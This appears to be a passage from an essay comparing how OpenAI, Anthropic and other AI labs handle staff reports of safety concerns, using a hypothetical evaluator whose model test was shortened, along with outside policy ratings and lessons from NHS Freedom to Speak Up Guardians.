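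How Compliance classifies her report determines what happens next. If the report appears to describe an intentional policy violation, investigators interview people, gather documents and decide whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. But the policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and safety concerns go through a review that is "not considered a formal investigation".

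In that review, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. This could work well if executives believed the test had run for two weeks. But if they knew about the change and accepted it, Compliance may conclude that the right people made the decision and close the case. The evaluator wanted someone to reconsider whether four days was enough, and the review may never do that.

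OpenAI's Compliance team can pass an employee's concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the employee can't require it to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, although the published policy doesn't explain how. Compliance will tell the employee when its review ends, but the policy sets no deadline and doesn't promise to give reasons. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for staff in safety roles, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no such commitment in the policy.

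If the launch is ten days away, the public will be using the model before the first monthly update is due. The policy doesn't provide for delaying a launch while Compliance reviews a concern.

At Anthropic, the evaluator would need to connect the shortened test to a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and she could ask informally whether shortening it was a breach. If neither that policy nor a Risk Report called for the full two weeks, she might have to use the general forum or go back to her colleagues.

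At Anthropic, an evaluator reports a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can get a test restarted. But the officer also shares the final decision on releases with the chief executive, and so may have approved the launch the evaluator is complaining about. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. The evaluator may not know whether the officer was involved, and therefore whom to report to. The Future of Life Institute found no promise that Anthropic would acknowledge a report within a week, give feedback within three months or hear an appeal.

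### When the company's lawyers receive the report

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could report misconduct to any member of the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same team would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. OpenAI has since given Compliance the central role in handling reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the change but could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, which still receives misconduct reports.

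This conflict would matter most if the evaluator lost her job and sued. She would want records showing who knew about her report and what they said about it. OpenAI might withhold some of them under *attorney-client privilege*, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. The client here is the company, so the evaluator could not waive the privilege. AIWI notes that the policy does not rule out using privilege this way.

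Company lawyers have good reason to take reports of a breach seriously, because correcting it early may prevent a lawsuit or a fine. They have less reason to press for a change when an employee objects to a danger that is legal.

Security staff can have a similar conflict. OpenAI lists its security investigators among the people who can receive misconduct reports, but its security staff also look for leaks. They questioned Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues before the company dismissed all three. An employee who has spoken to outside researchers might reasonably avoid reporting to security staff, even about something unrelated.

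AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It notes that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, and that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That figure overstates the danger of internal channels, because about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had also reported internally first, and a company can't easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report.

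### How outsiders rate the policies

Two outside assessments disagree sharply about OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, one of which was speak-up culture, including commitments such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

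OpenAI scored poorly because its safety framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in its separate Raising Concerns Policy. xAI's framework promises protection for staff who report a breach or warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, but the company has published little about how its channel works. The scores therefore measure what companies write in their safety frameworks, not how well they treat people who speak up.

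The Future of Life Institute rated 29 features from 0 to 10, using policies, codes of conduct, safety frameworks and companies' survey answers. It drew on international standards and gave no points where it found no information.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
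| Monitoring and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI received 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although its policy clearly describes such communication. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6, level with Google's. Google's score depends partly on survey answers that outsiders cannot check against a published policy.

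Companies scored low on investigations and monitoring. They have written detailed rules about who may report and what, but much less about what happens afterwards. None received any points for measuring whether its channel works or checking for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. OpenAI may contact someone who made a report 30 to 45 days after an investigation, mainly in cases such as harassment or discrimination, but it makes no such commitment for safety concerns.

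A company with a good policy can still treat its critics harshly. Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case was not about AI safety, but it could still show Meta's AI staff what might happen if they criticised the company after leaving.

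### The missing results

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies with more than 30 organisations and experts. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), OpenAI was then the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first, and then evidence of how well their channels work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

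Anthropic's publication that December was the campaign's clearest success, although the campaign may not have caused it. AIWI wrote that Anthropic had acted without pressure from regulators, but SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later. Drew noted in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act had introduced protections for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when it received AIWI's criticisms. The new version fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

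AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that another AI company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

Companies have less excuse for hiding the results of their reporting channels than for hiding model designs, because a count of reports needn't reveal anything technical. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has given METR some information about the use of its channel and has promised to monitor compliance with its policy, but it hasn't committed to publishing regular figures.

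In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and to pay less. That may reassure a lab worried that a large number of reports would look bad. Managers may have heard about problems early enough to fix them. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the study doesn't show that increasing the number of reports would reduce fines.

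The result applies best to concerns about misconduct. A lab could handle every report of fraud or harassment well, avoid lawsuits and still release a dangerous model.

### What insiders say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs before launching its campaign. It reported that a large share did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

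Another insider expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Milliken's interviewees described a similar fear. OpenAI's policy forbids deliberate isolation, but the evaluator would struggle to prove that colleagues had stopped inviting her to meetings because of her report.

These accounts are useful as examples, but they do not show how common distrust is. AIWI campaigns for better protection, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it. It did not say how many people it interviewed, what it asked them or what it found at each company. The interviews also predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision, so they cannot show whether either made staff more confident.

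AIWI has since designed a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what staff know about reporting concerns, what stops them from doing so and how companies evaluate the concerns staff report. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

The survey could provide the best evidence so far on why lab staff keep concerns to themselves, though it will have limits. Staff choose whether to take part, may leave out their employer's name, and will not see a comparison of companies. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. This contradiction may deter cautious employees from taking part.

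### Would hospital methods work at an AI lab?

Research on England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians offers more evidence on how to run a channel than on whether it prevents harm, but its lessons about independence and time still seem relevant to AI labs. A Guardian does not usually run the ward a nurse is complaining about, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on the releases that staff may object to. Guardians with other demanding jobs often had too little time for concerns, and the officer also manages the rest of the safety framework.

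Anthropic could let staff report directly to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees would need technical advice to judge a sabotage test and could not restart it themselves. But they could demand an answer from someone who can, much as a Guardian takes a problem to a hospital director.

Giving feedback should be the easiest lesson to apply. OpenAI could tell the evaluator whether executives knew the test had lasted only four days, why they accepted it, and what evidence would change their minds. She might still think they were wrong, but she would know they had considered her concern. An anonymous reporting line could leave lab staff in the same position as NHS staff, who were much more likely to feel safe raising a concern than to expect action on it.

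Labs could show staff that reports lead to action, for example by announcing internally that a team had restored a cancelled test after someone raised a concern. These announcements would have to leave out details that could help an attacker or identify the reporter. Secrecy also limits whom staff can consult. A nurse can discuss a staffing problem with her union fairly freely, but an evaluator may not be able to describe an unreleased model to anyone outside the company.

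Anonymity protects people less in a small team. Any of 40 nurses might have reported a shortage of night staff, but perhaps only six people knew about the shortened test. If two of them had objected to it in a meeting, their manager would have a good idea who reported it, even if the software was secure. Compliance could give the reporter some cover by checking several recent tests at once, though that would take longer.

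At an AI lab, the evaluator, her manager and the people reviewing her report may all own equity and stand to gain from a successful launch. Nurses don't own shares in their hospital, so the research on Guardians can't show how well a channel works when the people involved have that kind of stake.

Disagreements about strategy are the hardest to handle this way. Hospital staff and managers usually agree on what counts as harm to a patient, even if they argue about money. But a researcher who thinks the lab should slow down may be challenging the plan that its leaders consider safest. A Guardian could get the researcher an answer but could not settle the dispute. OpenAI's policy asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it had good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible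 advice for most decisions, but people can debate a release carefully and in good faith and still misjudge the danger.
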